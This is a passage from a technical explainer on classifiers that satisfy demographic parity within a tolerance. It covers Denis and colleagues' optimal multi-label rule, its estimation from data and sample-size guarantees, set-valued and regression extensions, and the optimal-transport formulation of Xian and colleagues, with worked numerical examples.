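In the 2024 journal version, Denis and colleagues also derived the best rule for an attribute with several values, such as ethnicity. The argument is easiest to follow if the parity gap is the largest difference between any two groups on any label. Each label then has one limit for every ordered pair of groups, and each limit has a multiplier. A group's net shift for a label, γ_{k,s}, is the sum of the multipliers for the limits on which its rate is too high, minus the sum for those on which its rate is too low. The best rule is

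g(x, s) = arg max_k [ π_s p_k(x, s) − γ_{k,s} ].

Every multiplier adds to one group's shift and subtracts the same amount from another's, so each label's shifts add up to zero over the groups. For the same reason the cheapest set of multipliers that produces given shifts has a total of half the sum of their absolute values. The shifts of the best rule therefore minimise

Σ_s E[ max_k ( π_s p_k(X, s) − γ_{k,s} ) | s ] + (ε/2) Σ_k Σ_s |γ_{k,s}|.

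With two groups, γ_{k,1} = λ_k and γ_{k,−1} = −λ_k, and the formula becomes H again.

A multiplier can be positive only if the rates of its two groups for that label differ by exactly ε. Those groups have the highest and lowest rates, so every group strictly between them has a shift of zero. For example, if the uniform-score population gains a third group of the same size, with scores spread evenly from 0.1 to 0.9, the Bayes classifier accepts 50% of the new group and 62.5% and 37.5% of the other two. At ε = 0.1, the best thresholds for those two are 0.56 and 0.44, which bring their acceptance rates to 55% and 45%. The new group keeps its threshold of 0.50, so its decisions do not change.

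This also answers a question that Zeng and colleagues left to future work. They derived the rule for two labels and many groups under exact parity, where every limit is an equation. They pointed out that with a tolerance, nobody knows in advance which limits will hold with equality. The minimisation determines which ones do, because limits with room to spare get multipliers of zero.

Adding a constant to all of one group's shifts does not change that group's decisions, so with K labels and M groups there are (K − 1)(M − 1) numbers to find. That is one number, β, for two labels and two groups, and twelve for five labels and four groups.

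### A claim to be first

Denis and colleagues describe their work as, to their knowledge, "the first statistical analysis in approximate fairness context". Menon and Williamson had already characterised the best classifier within a tolerance for two labels in 2017, along with the shape of the trade-off between fairness and accuracy. The claim would therefore be wrong if it were about that classifier.

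"Statistical analysis" can also mean guarantees for a classifier estimated from a finite sample. Denis and colleagues prove such guarantees, but they were not the first to do so either. In 2018, Alekh Agarwal and colleagues published a training method that accepts a tolerance. Chzhen and colleagues credit them with proving that both the error and the unfairness converge to the right values, as long as the family of possible classifiers is limited in complexity. Denis and colleagues do not need this limit, because their guarantee on the gap holds for any scores.

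Denis and colleagues added the combination of an explicit formula for the best ε-fair rule, for any number of labels, and guarantees for the version estimated from data. Singer and colleagues mention a 2023 method by Xian and colleagues that also produces ε-fair classifiers for many labels, using optimal transport, the mathematics of moving one distribution onto another as efficiently as possible. They consider the approach of Denis and colleagues simpler in its statistical analysis and faster to compute.

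### Predicting a number

The many-label theory also applies to models that predict a quantity, such as a salary. Denis describes the method, which comes from earlier joint work. The developer rescales the quantity to lie between −1 and 1, allows only predictions on a grid with steps of 1/L, and treats each of the 2L + 1 grid points as a label. Parity then means that the model predicts each grid point at the same rate for both groups. The best rule again adds a shift for each grid point and group, but to the squared distance between the grid point and the expected value instead of to a probability.

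Restricting predictions to the grid increases the mean squared error by at most 2√Var(Y)/L + 1/L² over the best fair prediction, where Var(Y) is the variance of the quantity being predicted. If the variance is 0.25, the bound is 0.11 for L = 10, which is large compared with the variance. For L = 100 the bound is about 0.01, but the developer must then balance 201 labels.

### Returning several labels

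*Set to Be Fair* (Cohen, Denis and Hebiri, 2025) derives the best classifier under exact parity that returns a set of labels for each person. This is useful when two labels are almost equally probable. For example, a doctor may prefer a short list of possible diagnoses to a single one that is often wrong. The classifier makes an error when the true label is not in the set. Since a set of all the labels would never be wrong, the user limits the average size of the sets.

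Parity now requires every label to appear in the sets of each group equally often. Under the same kind of continuity assumption, the best rule includes label k for a person in group s whenever

p_k(x, s) ≥ λ + γ_{k,s}/π_s.

Here λ is the multiplier for the size limit, and for each label the shifts γ_{k,s} sum to zero over the groups. Each label's thresholds therefore average to λ when weighted by group size, the same kind of balance that Corbett-Davies and colleagues found for detention.

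The rule has a simpler description if the probabilities have a positive density. Each label has its own share, and the rule includes the label in the sets of that share of every group, starting with the people for whom it is most probable. The shares add up to the permitted average set size, and the multipliers are needed only to divide that size among the labels.

With equal groups, the earlier shifts were 0.04, −0.02 and 0 for group 1, and the opposite for group −1. If λ is 0.30, these shifts give thresholds for labels 1, 2 and 3 of 0.38, 0.26 and 0.30 in group 1, and 0.22, 0.34 and 0.30 in group −1. The person with probabilities of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25 then gets labels 1 and 2 in either group. If the user tightened the size limit until λ reached 0.36, with the same shifts, the person would get only label 2 in group 1 and only label 1 in group −1. Larger sets can thus remove some of the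 unequal treatment that single labels require.

Parity of this kind makes the average set size equal across groups, because that average is the sum of the labels' rates, but the groups can still differ in other ways. Suppose half of group 1 gets the set {1, 2} and the other half gets an empty set, while half of group −1 gets {1} and the other half gets {2}. Each label appears for half of each group, so the classifier satisfies parity, although half of group 1 gets no label.

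Cohen and colleagues chose exact parity because they considered a tolerance hard to interpret and calibrate. They instead reduce the error by letting the sets grow, which users can see. A tolerance could still be combined with larger sets, because the inclusion rates enter the Lagrangian in the same way as the decision rates did. It would add the same term, (ε/2) Σ_k Σ_s |γ_{k,s}|, to the function that determines the shifts.

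## 2021 to 2024: estimating that classifier from data

The best ε-fair rule depends on three unknown quantities: the true probability of each label for each person, the groups' shares of the population, and the multipliers. Denis and colleagues use a plug-in method, which estimates all three and puts the estimates into the formula. They estimate the probabilities from a labelled sample of n cases, and the shares and multipliers from a separate calibration sample of N cases.

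### The procedure

1. Train any model that gives each label a score p̂_k(x, s). It can be a logistic regression, a random forest or a model that the organisation already has.
2. Add a random number to every score, drawn evenly from between 0 and u. The experiments used u = 0.00001. Write p̄_k for the result.
3. In the calibration sample, compute each group's share π̂_s. Then find the non-negative multipliers that minimise Ĥ, which is the dual function H from the previous section with π̂_s and p̄_k in place of the true values and averages over the sample in place of averages over the population.
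4. For a new person, add fresh noise to the scores and choose the label with the largest value of π̂_s p̄_k(x, s) − s(λ̂_k⁽¹⁾ − λ̂_k⁽²⁾).

With two labels, step 3 reduces to finding a single number, β. For example, suppose that in a sample of ten people per group, group 1's scores run from 0.24 to 0.96 in steps of 0.08, and group −1's scores are 0.04, 0.12, 0.20, 0.28, 0.36, 0.45, 0.52, 0.60, 0.68 and 0.76. At a threshold of 1/2, the rule accepts six people from group 1 and four from group −1, so the gap in the sample is 0.2.

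Raising β moves the threshold to 0.5 + β for group 1 and 0.5 − β for group −1. At β = 0.05 the rule starts to accept the person in group −1 with a score of 0.45, and the gap falls to 0.1. At β = 0.06 it stops accepting the person in group 1 with a score of 0.56, and the gap falls to zero. The slope of Ĥ is ε minus the gap in the sample, so for ε = 0.1 every β between 0.05 and 0.06 minimizes Ĥ. For ε = 0.05 no β gives a gap of 0.05 in the sample, and the minimum is at β = 0.06, where one person's score equals the threshold. In general the gap in the sample can miss the tolerance by a few people per group, and this error shrinks quickly as the sample grows.

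The noise in step 2 handles larger ties by spreading people with the same score over an interval of width 0.00001, so a threshold inside that interval can accept any share of them.

### Smoothing the maximum

The function Ĥ is convex, but it has kinks wherever a person's best label changes, which rules out the usual fast optimisation methods. Denis and colleagues therefore replace the maximum with a soft-max, a weighted average in which each value a_k has a weight proportional to exp(a_k/T), so larger values get much larger weights. They set the temperature T to 0.005 and minimise the smoothed function with sequential quadratic programming, a standard method for constrained problems. They also considered searching the original function by random sampling, but the running time of that method grows much faster with the number of labels.

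If a person's two best values are 0.195 and 0.160, the soft-max is 0.19497. If they are 0.195 and 0.194, it is 0.1946. With two labels, the soft-max is never more than 0.0014 below the maximum. But this weighted average is not convex, so the search could in principle stop at a point that is not the minimum of Ĥ, while the guarantees below apply to the exact minimum.

The smoothing can also cancel the effect of the noise, because a temperature of 0.005 is 500 times larger than the noise. In the yes-or-no example from 2016, 70% of group −1 has a score of 0.4, and the best rule for ε = 0.1 accepts one in seven of them. The smoothed function treats people close to the threshold as partly accepted. Its minimum puts group −1's threshold at about 0.404, where the tied people count as one-seventh accepted. The final rule, which takes the largest value, then rejects all of them, so the gap stays at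 0.2, twice the tolerance. A developer whose model gives only a few distinct scores should check the gap after smoothing or use a temperature well below the size of the noise.

Later work dealt with this by using the smoothed weights as the decision itself. Chzhen, Hebiri and Taturyan (2025), in *Randomized multi-class classification under system constraints*, give each person a label at random, with probabilities proportional to exp(shifted score/T). At the minimum of the smoothed function, this randomised rule meets the tolerance without assuming anything about ties. Its error rate is at most T·log K higher than the best rule's, where log is the natural logarithm. At T = 0.005 that is 0.35 percentage points for two labels and 0.9 points for six. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification*, use the same kind of rule and show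 that making T very small has a drawback, because the part of their bound on the gap that comes from sampling error grows in proportion to 1/T.

### What the guarantee on the gap covers

For any ε, including zero, and any scoring model, Denis and colleagues prove that

E[U(ĝ)] ≤ ε + C/√N,

where ĝ is the estimated rule, U is its parity gap in the population, and the constant C depends only on the number of labels and the share of the smaller group. A model that guesses at random would satisfy this bound as well as a good one. The argument has three steps:

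1. At the minimum of Ĥ, the gap in the calibration sample is at most ε, apart from a few ties.
2. The gap in the population differs from the gap in the sample by sampling error. Since the procedure picks the multipliers after seeing the sample, the proof has to bound this error for every possible choice of multipliers at once.
3. Whether a person gets label k depends only on how far p̄_k leads each other label's score. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality limits how far a sample of size N can misjudge the distribution of one such lead. The chance of an error above v at any cut-off is at most 2·exp(−2Nv²), whatever the distribution.

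The preprint's proof of the third step is complete only for two labels. With more, it bounds the error in a label's share by the sum of the errors in the separate comparisons, which is not a valid bound. If label 1 beats label 2 for half of a group and, independently, beats label 3 for half, a quarter of the group should get label 1. But a sample could match both halves exactly and still contain nobody for whom label 1 beats both. The 1/√N rate still holds, because standard Vapnik–Chervonenkis theory bounds the error for all such combinations of cut-offs at once, but the constant changes.

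The guarantee holds for any distribution, but new cases must come from the same distribution as the calibration sample. In the uniform-score population with ε = 0.1, if group −1's scores all fell by 0.05 after calibration, its acceptance rate would drop from 45% to about 39%, and the gap would grow to about 0.16.

The bound is also on the average gap over many possible calibration samples. In any one sample the gap can land on either side of ε, and when the constraint matters it is above ε about half the time. An organisation that needs a gap of at most 0.1 should therefore aim lower. For the uniform-score population, the normal approximation gives these figures:

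| Calibration cases per group | Typical sampling error in the gap | Target that keeps the gap within 0.1 in 95% of samples | Error rate at that target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.032 | 0.048 | 29.6% |
| 5,000 | 0.010 | 0.084 | 29.3% |
| 50,000 | 0.003 | 0.095 | 29.2% |

With a perfectly known population the error would be 29.2%, so with 500 cases per group the safety margin adds about 0.4 points.

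### The guarantee for a single calibration

Denis and colleagues also prove a version that holds with high probability for one calibration sample. Choose δ between 0 and 1 and let

C_δ = 4K·√(2 log(4K/δ)).

The theorem requires that N is at least 2 log(1/δ)/π_min² and that

ε > √2·C_δ / √(π_min·N),

where π_min is the smaller group's share, so π_min·N is the number of calibration cases that the smaller group should have. Then, with probability at least 1 − (K + 2)δ, one of two things is true. Either the gap is within C_δ/√N_min of ε, where N_min is the smaller group's actual number of cases, or it is below that range and every multiplier is zero, so the procedure has left the model's decisions alone. These are the best rule's two cases, with a margin for sampling error.

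For K = 2, δ = 0.01 and ε = 0.1, C_δ is about 29.3, so the smaller group needs

2·C_δ²/ε² ≈ 171,000 calibration cases.

That is 342,000 people in total with equal groups, and 1.7 million with a 10% minority. With that many, the organisation learns with 96% confidence that the gap is within about 0.07 of the tolerance, so between 0.03 and 0.17. The required number grows with 1/ε², so a tolerance of 0.05 needs four times as many.

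The experiments were much smaller than this. The table assumes that the formula holds as written for more than two labels and that the tests on real data also kept a fifth of the cases for calibration.

| Test | Labels | Cases needed in the smaller group | Calibration sample, both groups together |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRUG and CRIME | 2 | 171,000 | about 400 |
| DRUG | 4 | 755,000 | about 380 |
| CRIME | 5 | 1.2 million | about 400 |
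| Synthetic data | 6 | 1.8 million | 1,000 |

With two labels, the high-probability theorem would require about 1,700 cases in the smaller group even for a tolerance of 1, which every classifier meets. It therefore does not apply to any of the reported experiments, and most organisations could not use it to certify a classifier.

The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the method may need fewer than 171,000 cases. The proof establishes a bound about four times smaller than the theorem's C_δ, and because the sample size depends on the square of this constant, that alone reduces the requirement to about 11,000. With two labels there is only one cut-off per group to estimate, and applying the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality directly to the two cut-offs gives the same precision and confidence with about 1,900 cases. This is still a worst case over all distributions and cut-offs.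 For the uniform-score population, the normal approximation gives about 420.

### What the guarantee on errors covers

A rule that slightly exceeds the tolerance can make fewer errors than the best ε-fair rule, so comparing errors alone would favor a rule that breaks the constraint. Denis and colleagues instead compare rules by fair-risk, the Lagrangian from their proof of the best rule, evaluated at the best multipliers. In the uniform-score population with ε = 0.1, a rule with a gap of 0.12 has an error of 29.09%, below the best ε-fair rule's 29.20%. The multiplier is 0.06, so the extra 0.02 in the gap adds 0.12 points, giving a fair-risk of 29.21%.

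If the differences between the true probabilities vary continuously and N/log N is at least 2/π_min², the estimated rule's expected fair-risk exceeds the best possible by at most a constant times

E‖p̂ − p‖₁ + Σ_s E|π̂_s − π_s| + log(N)/√N + u.

The first part is the average error of the scores, summed over the labels, and is usually the largest. Calibration cannot reduce it. If the scores converge to the true probabilities, the noise shrinks to zero, and both samples grow, the rule's error converges to that of the best ε-fair classifier.

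How fast this happens depends on the model and the number of features d. If the true probabilities change smoothly with the features (technically, are Lipschitz), some standard methods estimate them with an error of order n^(−1/(2+d)). With 20 features, as in the synthetic study, halving this bound would take about four million (2²²) times as much data. Like the 171,000, this is a worst case, and the error can shrink much faster with a model that suits the data.

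Convergence is faster under a margin condition, which limits how many people can be nearly tied between two labels. Denis and colleagues assume that the difference between any two labels' probabilities has a bounded density in each group. If the scores are off by at most η, they change the decision only for people whose two best options are within about 2η of each other. The share of such people is proportional to η, and each changed decision adds at most about 2η expected errors, so the total loss is proportional to η² instead of η. If the probabilities are only Lipschitz in d features, the rate is about n^(−2/(2+d)), so with 20 features, halving the bound takes about 2,000 times as much data. Denis and colleagues say that rates faster than n^(−1/2) are possible under the margin condition. Lipschitz probabilities give such a rate only when there is a single feature, but smoother probabilities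 allow more features.

The preprint gives log²(N)/N for the calibration part of this faster bound. Its written proof, however, reuses the earlier estimate of log(N)/√N for that part, so it supports only the slower rate. This affects how much calibration data is enough. With two features and 10,000 labelled cases, the slower rate means that about 10,000 calibration cases, not 100, are needed before the scores become the main source of error, ignoring logarithms. Cases without labels are often cheap, so this may matter little in practice. (Other researchers have studied the best rates that any method could achieve.)

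### Six labels on synthetic data

Denis and colleagues first tested the method on artificial data, where they could control the relation between group and label. Six labels are equally common, and the points for each label come from ten overlapping Gaussian clusters in 20 dimensions. For half of the labels, a person belongs to group 1 with probability p, and for the other half with probability 1 − p. At p = 0.5, group and label are unrelated. At the default of p = 0.75, each label that is more common in group 1 applies to 25% of group 1 and about 8% of group −1, so even a perfect predictor has a parity gap of about 0.17.

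Each of the 30 runs used 5,000 cases: 3,000 to train a random forest, 1,000 for calibration and 1,000 for testing. A random forest averages the votes of many decision trees. The researchers reported the results as plots.

Each time they lowered ε, from 0.15 to 0.10, 0.05 and 0, both the gap and accuracy fell. At ε = 0.15 the adjusted forest was almost the same as the original, whose gap was already about 0.15. In another test they varied p from 0.5 to 0.99. The adjusted forest matched the original until the original's gap reached the tolerance, after which the adjusted forest's gap stayed close to ε. The improvement over the original was largest at p = 0.9 and 0.99.

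The test samples are too small for the plots to show the gap to within a hundredth. With about 500 people per group and six labels, each given to about a sixth of people, a classifier with no gap in the population would still show an average gap of about 0.04 in a test, because the parity gap is the largest of six random differences. Averaging over 30 runs does not remove this upward bias, so a measured gap of 0.04 at ε = 0 would not be a failure.

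### Calibrating on the training data

The guarantees assume that the calibration sample is independent of the training data. When Denis and colleagues trained and calibrated the forest on the same 80% of the data and tested it on the rest, the calibrated forest's gap could be larger than the original forest's, and accuracy also fell.

This probably happens because a random forest fits its training cases too closely, so it scores them much more confidently than it scores new people. In the uniform-score population, 60% of group 1 and 40% of group −1 have a true label of 1. Suppose a model gives every training case with label 1 a score of about 0.85 and every other training case a score of about 0.15, but gives new people correct scores. The gap on the training data is 0.2. Calibration to ε = 0.1 has to reverse some of these confident decisions, which requires β ≈ 0.35 and thresholds of about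 0.85 and 0.15. Applied to new people, those thresholds accept 19% of group 1 and 81% of group −1. The gap is then about 0.62 in favour of group −1, compared with 0.25 in favour of group 1 without adjustment, and the error rises from 28.75% to about 44%.

If all the available data have labels, the developer has to set some aside and ignore their labels, which leaves fewer cases for training. Denis and colleagues did this in their comparisons, so they trained their own model on only part of the data that the competing methods used.

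### Drug use and crime

The tests on real data used two small datasets. DRUG contains demographic information and personality measures for 1,885 survey respondents. The task is to predict their cannabis use in four categories (never, not in the past year, in the past year, in the past day) or in two, and the groups are people with and without a college degree. CRIME describes 1,994 communities in the United States. The task is to predict a community's level of violent crime, in five equally large bands or in two, and the groups depend on ethnicity. Parity in CRIME therefore concerns how a classifier treats communities, not individuals.

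The researchers applied their adjustment to logistic regression, random forests and LightGBM, which builds decision trees one after another to correct earlier errors. They compared the results with four alternatives: the unadjusted models; Fair-projection, another post-processing method, which reweights a trained model's outputs; and two methods that act during training, Fairlearn's and one based on an adversarial network.

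| Alternative | Labels | Reported result of the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 2, 4 and 5 | The adjustment reduced the gap to near the chosen ε; accuracy rose slightly as ε rose |
| Fair-projection | 2, 4 and 5 | Smaller gaps at ε = 0; competitive accuracy, with two labels for ε of 0.1 or more |
| Fairlearn | 2 | Similar gaps; similar accuracy, but better with random forests |
| Adversarial network | 2 | Smaller gaps and higher accuracy |

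The results support the claim that the method works with different models and keeps the gap near a chosen value. They are weaker evidence that it is more accurate than competing methods. The adversarial method used a neural network with fixed settings, while the researchers tuned the random forests and LightGBM, so some of the adversarial method's disadvantage may come from the network. With more than two labels, the only comparison was with Fair-projection. The 30 repetitions reuse the same two datasets, so the spread between runs does not show how results would vary on other data.

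Small samples also make differences of a few hundredths between methods hard to interpret. If the calibration and test samples each had 190 people per group, and acceptance rates were near a half, a two-label method that aimed at exact parity would still show an average gap of about 0.06. Setting the thresholds and measuring the gap would contribute about equally to the variation behind that figure.

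### Later tests

All of these experiments used small tables of data and date from before 2025. *Fairness Meets Privacy* (Say, Denis and Pinot, 2025) reran the method on the same kind of synthetic data, with 10,000 cases, six labels and 30 repetitions. It used logistic regression instead of a random forest and trained it without the group. Its main aim was to add differential privacy, a guarantee that the output reveals little about any one person in the data. To do this, it added noise to the scores, the group shares and each step of the search for the multipliers.

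Their version replaces the soft-max with log-sum-exp, T·log Σ_k exp(a_k/T), which is smooth and, unlike the soft-max, convex. It gave essentially the same gaps and accuracy as the original method without the privacy noise, and the results remained close with the noise. The repetition was successful but not independent, since Denis worked on both papers.

Say and colleagues also prove a bound that the original lacked. The expected gap of the smoothed version is at most ε plus a constant times log(N)/√N, even with the privacy noise. The proof requires the search to take steps no longer than 2T, and the simple form of the bound assumes N² steps. The experiments used T = 0.00001 and 100 steps whose lengths fell from 1 to 0.1, so the theorem does not explain their good results.

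They also tested the private version on the Adult income data, which has 48,842 records, with sex as the sensitive attribute. It had lower error than earlier private methods at similar or smaller gaps, and its results were close to those of the same method without privacy noise. That comparison did not include the original method of Denis and colleagues.

Zhang and colleagues used larger and more varied data, including Adult, Brazilian school exam results (ENEM), American census incomes (ACSIncome) and celebrity photographs (CelebA), with at least four labels in every dataset except Adult. They did not compare against the method of Denis and colleagues because its rule needs each person's group at the time of the decision, and they were studying rules that do not. Their limits also compare each group's rate with the overall rate instead of the other group's, so with two groups of equal size,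 their limit of 0.05 permits a parity gap of 0.1.

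## 2022 to 2024: the least error possible and the least data needed

Denis and colleagues proved that the best ε-fair rule can be written as a set of shifts to the labels' scores. The same rule comes from finding the fewest errors a classifier can make when the share of each group that gets each label is fixed in advance. Xian, Yin and Zhao (2022) solved this problem with optimal transport, for any number of groups and labels, in *Fair and Optimal Classification via Post-Processing*. Other researchers then worked out how many cases a developer needs to find the rule, and how many to be confident that it stays within the tolerance.

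### From scores to labels as a transport problem

Optimal transport is the mathematics of moving things at the lowest cost. Suppose we know how much of a product each warehouse holds, how much each shop needs, and the cost of moving one unit from each warehouse to each shop. A transport plan specifies how much to send from each warehouse to each shop, and the optimal plan has the lowest total cost. If the unit costs are distances, that total is the Wasserstein-1 distance between the distributions of supply and demand.

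In classification, the warehouses are the people, grouped by their scores, and the shops are the labels. Giving label k to a person with probabilities p₁, …, p_K is a mistake with probability 1 − p_k, so that is the cost of the move. To turn it into a distance, write label k as a list with 1 in position k and 0 elsewhere. The absolute differences between this list and the person's probabilities add up to

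(1 − p_k) + Σ_{j≠k} p_j = 2(1 − p_k),

which is twice the chance of a mistake. The least error for fixed label shares is therefore half the Wasserstein-1 distance between the distribution of the true scores and the distribution of the labels.

In one example, a group has three types of people, and the classifier must give label 1 to 50% of the group, label 2 to 30% and label 3 to 20%.

| Type | Share of the group | Probabilities of labels 1, 2, 3 | Cost of labels 1, 2, 3 | Optimal plan |
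|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 | 0.40, 0.70, 0.90 | all to label 1 |
| B | 40% | 0.50, 0.40, 0.10 | 0.50, 0.60, 0.90 | a quarter to label 1, the rest to label 2 |
| C | 20% | 0.20, 0.30, 0.50 | 0.80, 0.70, 0.50 | all to label 3 |

Without the requirement, types A and B would get label 1 and type C would get label 3, and the error would be 46%. To meet the requirement, 30% of the group must move from label 1 to label 2. Moving a person of type A adds 0.3 expected errors and moving one of type B adds 0.1, so the plan moves people of type B, which raises the error to 49%.

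### Parity within ε as a choice of destinations

Demographic parity restricts only the label shares, and a group-aware rule can use a separate plan for each group. Write r_s for the distribution of true scores in group s, q_s for the label shares the group ends up with, and W₁ for the Wasserstein-1 distance. Xian and colleagues prove that the least error of any ε-fair classifier is

min Σ_s (π_s/2)·W₁(r_s, q_s),

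where the minimum runs over all label shares q_s that differ between groups by at most ε on every label. At ε = 0 both groups need the same shares. The best common choice is a kind of weighted average of the groups' score distributions, which the theory of optimal transport calls a barycentre. A positive tolerance relaxes this, because each group can then have its own destination as long as the destinations are close.

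To continue the example, suppose group 1 consists of types A, B and C, and group −1 is the same size. In group −1, 40% of people have probabilities of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10 for the three labels, another 40% have 0.20, 0.70 and 0.10, and the remaining 20% have 0.20, 0.30 and 0.50. The Bayes classifier assigns the labels at rates of 80%, 0% and 20% in group 1 and 40%, 40% and 20% in group −1, so the parity gap is 0.4. The overall error is 42%. At ε = 0.1, the correction that adds the least error is the plan in the table. It changes group 1's rates to 50%, 30% and 20%, leaves group −1's rates unchanged, and raises the error to 43.5%. Exact parity moves everyone of type B to label 2 and raises the error to 44%.

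If the true labels are fully predictable, the scores are already labels and the formula simplifies. With two groups, exact parity then raises the error rate by the smaller group's share times the total variation distance between the groups' true label shares. That distance was 0.10 in the earlier hiring example, so if the star ratings were true labels and women made up 20% of candidates, exact parity would add 2 percentage points of error.

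When labels are not fully predictable, parity can increase error even if the groups have equal base rates. In an example from Xian and colleagues, a third of each group has label 1. The features identify those people perfectly in group 1 but carry no information in group −1, where everyone has a score of 1/3. The Bayes classifier therefore accepts a third of group 1 and nobody in group −1. If the groups are the same size, its error is 16.7%. The least error under exact parity is 22.2%, reached by accepting a third of group −1 as well. The increase depends on the whole distribution of scores in each group, not only on its average.

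### The transport problem and the multipliers

The transport problem is a linear programme. Let γ_s(i, k) be the share of group s that is of type i and gets label k. The programme minimises

Σ_s π_s Σ_i Σ_k (1 − p_k(i))·γ_s(i, k)

under two sets of conditions. Everyone of each type must get some label, and for every label the two groups' totals, Σ_i γ₁(i, k) and Σ_i γ₋₁(i, k), may differ by at most ε.

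Every linear programme has a dual, with one variable for each condition of the original and the same optimal value. The dual variables for the conditions on the gap are the multipliers λ_k⁽¹⁾ and λ_k⁽²⁾ of Denis and colleagues, and λ_k is again their difference. The dual problem is to maximise 1 − H, the lower bound on the error from the proof of their theorem. Minimising H is therefore the dual of finding the optimal transport plan.

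In the example, the multipliers satisfy λ₁ − λ₂ = 0.05. For a person of type B in group 1, the values for labels 1 and 2 are 0.5·0.50 − λ₁ and 0.5·0.40 − λ₂. These are equal, so the plan can divide type B between the two labels. Setting λ₁ = 0.05 and the other shifts to zero gives H = 0.565, and 1 − H is the 43.5% found above.

The transport version needs no continuity assumption and produces the split plan directly, but it has a variable for every combination of person and label, which is a lot for a large sample. The dual version has only a few variables, however many people there are.

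A plan computed from a sample also covers only the scores in that sample, and a new applicant's score will usually be slightly different. Xian and colleagues therefore use the plan to divide the possible scores in each group into regions, one for each label. The rule adds a number to each label's probability and picks the label with the largest sum, as in the rule of Denis and colleagues. A second small programme finds numbers that reproduce the plan on the sample. With three labels, the regions meet along a Y-shaped boundary whose centre moves with the numbers. Often a range of numbers fits, and choosing from the middle of the range worked better on new cases in their preliminary tests.

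### The cost of wrong scores

Suppose a developer uses estimated scores f instead of the true probabilities f*, but knows the distribution of f in each group. The adjusted classifier is still ε-fair, since its label shares are what the plan makes them. Its error exceeds the least possible ε-fair error by at most

E‖f − f*‖₁,

the average over people of the summed absolute errors in their scores.

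For any classifier, the error computed from f differs from the true error by at most half of E‖f − f*‖₁, because f's probability for any one label is off by at most half the summed differences across labels. The adjusted classifier has the lowest computed error among ε-fair classifiers. Its true error therefore exceeds that of the best ε-fair classifier by at most E‖f − f*‖₁, with half coming from the gap between computed and true error for each of the two classifiers.

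This bound has no unspecified constant, unlike Denis and colleagues' bound on fair-risk, but it leaves out sampling error. It can also be very loose. Suppose every score in the uniform-score population were 0.05 too high, ignoring the cap at 1. The theorem would allow about 10 percentage points of extra error. At exact parity, the thresholds would land on true scores of 0.55 and 0.35 instead of 0.60 and 0.40, which would raise the error by only 0.3 points, from 30% to 30.3%.

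A stronger result holds when the scores are calibrated within each group, meaning that among members of the group with the same scores, each label occurs as often as the scores predict. The adjusted classifier is then the best ε-fair rule that uses only the scores and the group. A developer with labelled data can recalibrate the scores first. Xian and colleagues did not do this in their experiments, but they suggest it could raise accuracy.

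### Benchmarks, and a rival with another objective

Xian and colleagues tested the method on logistic-regression scores from four datasets, and reported accuracy only as curves. It kept the gap close to the chosen ε when there was enough data. Its curves were generally better than those of Fair-projection, most clearly on BiasBios, where the task is to identify 28 occupations from short biographies. On American census incomes with five ethnic groups and five income bands, some gap remained even at ε = 0. They mainly suspect a shortage of data for the smaller groups, since their bound on the excess gap grows with √(K/(n·π_min)), where n is the number of calibration cases. (The constant C_δ of Denis and colleagues grows faster, in proportion to K.)

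The linear programme is fast for two labels and slow for many. The table gives the seconds each method took at its strictest tolerance.

| Dataset | Groups | Labels | Calibration cases | Transport, one processor core | Fair-projection, graphics processor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Communities & Crime | 4 | 5 | 698 | 0.38 | 13 |
| Adult | 2 | 2 | 17,095 | 0.43 | 15 |
| Census incomes | 2 | 2 | 116,515 | 2.56 | 33 |
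| Census incomes | 5 | 5 | 116,515 | 109 | 38 |
| BiasBios | 2 | 28 | 137,698 | 797 | 99 |

*Beyond Adult and COMPAS*, published in 2022 by Wael Alghamdi and colleagues, introduced fair-projection. This method finds new scores that are as close as possible to the old ones while limiting how far the groups' average scores can differ. It measures closeness with a statistical divergence, such as the Kullback–Leibler divergence Σ_k q_k·log(q_k/p_k) between new scores q and old scores p, which makes it an information projection. With the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the solution multiplies each score by a factor that depends on the label and the group, then rescales the results to add up to 1, whereas the best ε-fair rule adds a shift.

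The larger difference is in what the two methods minimise. A small divergence means that the new scores resemble the old ones, which is useful if people will use the scores themselves. It does not necessarily mean few errors, and Xian and colleagues point out that Alghamdi and colleagues did not directly relate divergence to error.

The uniform-score population shows how much they can differ. The groups' average scores are 0.6 and 0.4, so at a tolerance of 0.2 the projection leaves every score unchanged. If the user then gives each person the more probable label, the decisions have a gap of 0.25, above the tolerance. If the user instead draws each label at random, using the scores as probabilities, the gap is exactly 0.2, but the error is 37.3%, compared with 28.8% for the best rule at that tolerance.

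### Ties and when a rule needs chance

In the three-label example at ε = 0.1, the classifier can't tell people of type B apart, yet a quarter of them get label 1 and the rest get label 2. A classifier can produce this split by drawing each person's label at random with those probabilities. Zeng and colleagues' 2022 manuscript includes the random draw in its formula for two labels. Their best rule has a threshold for each group and a probability of accepting people whose score is exactly at their group's threshold.

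The gap determines this probability. Suppose only group −1 has people exactly at its threshold. Write a_s for the share of group s above its threshold and e₋₁ for the share of group −1 at it. Accepting the tied people with probability τ makes the gap a₁ − a₋₁ − τ·e₋₁, and setting it equal to ε gives

τ = (a₁ − a₋₁ − ε) / e₋₁.

In the yes-or-no example from the section on randomised thresholds, the formula gives 0.1/0.7 = 1/7 at ε = 0.1, the same value as before.

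The tiny noise that Denis and colleagues add to the scores serves the same purpose without a formula. Xian and colleagues also add noise when many people share the same scores. They show that, for calibrated scores, this raises the error by at most the average total size of the noise on one person's scores. With six labels and noise drawn uniformly between 0 and 0.00001, as in the experiments of Denis and colleagues, that limit is 0.003 percentage points.

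Parity requires randomization only if a sizeable share of a group ties exactly at the decision boundary and the tolerance falls between the gap left by moving all of them and the gap left by moving none. In the three-label example, exact parity needs no randomization because all of type B moves together. A deterministic rule can also move all of type B at ε = 0.1, with 44% error instead of 43.5%. That difference is small, but in the yes-or-no example a deterministic rule had to accept everybody or reject everybody.

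A developer who objects to lotteries can sometimes break ties with a feature instead. If tied people differ in something irrelevant to the label, such as the hour at which they applied, a cut-off on that feature gives the right rate with the same number of errors. This makes the decision repeatable, though it is still as arbitrary as a lottery.

### The slowest and fastest possible learning

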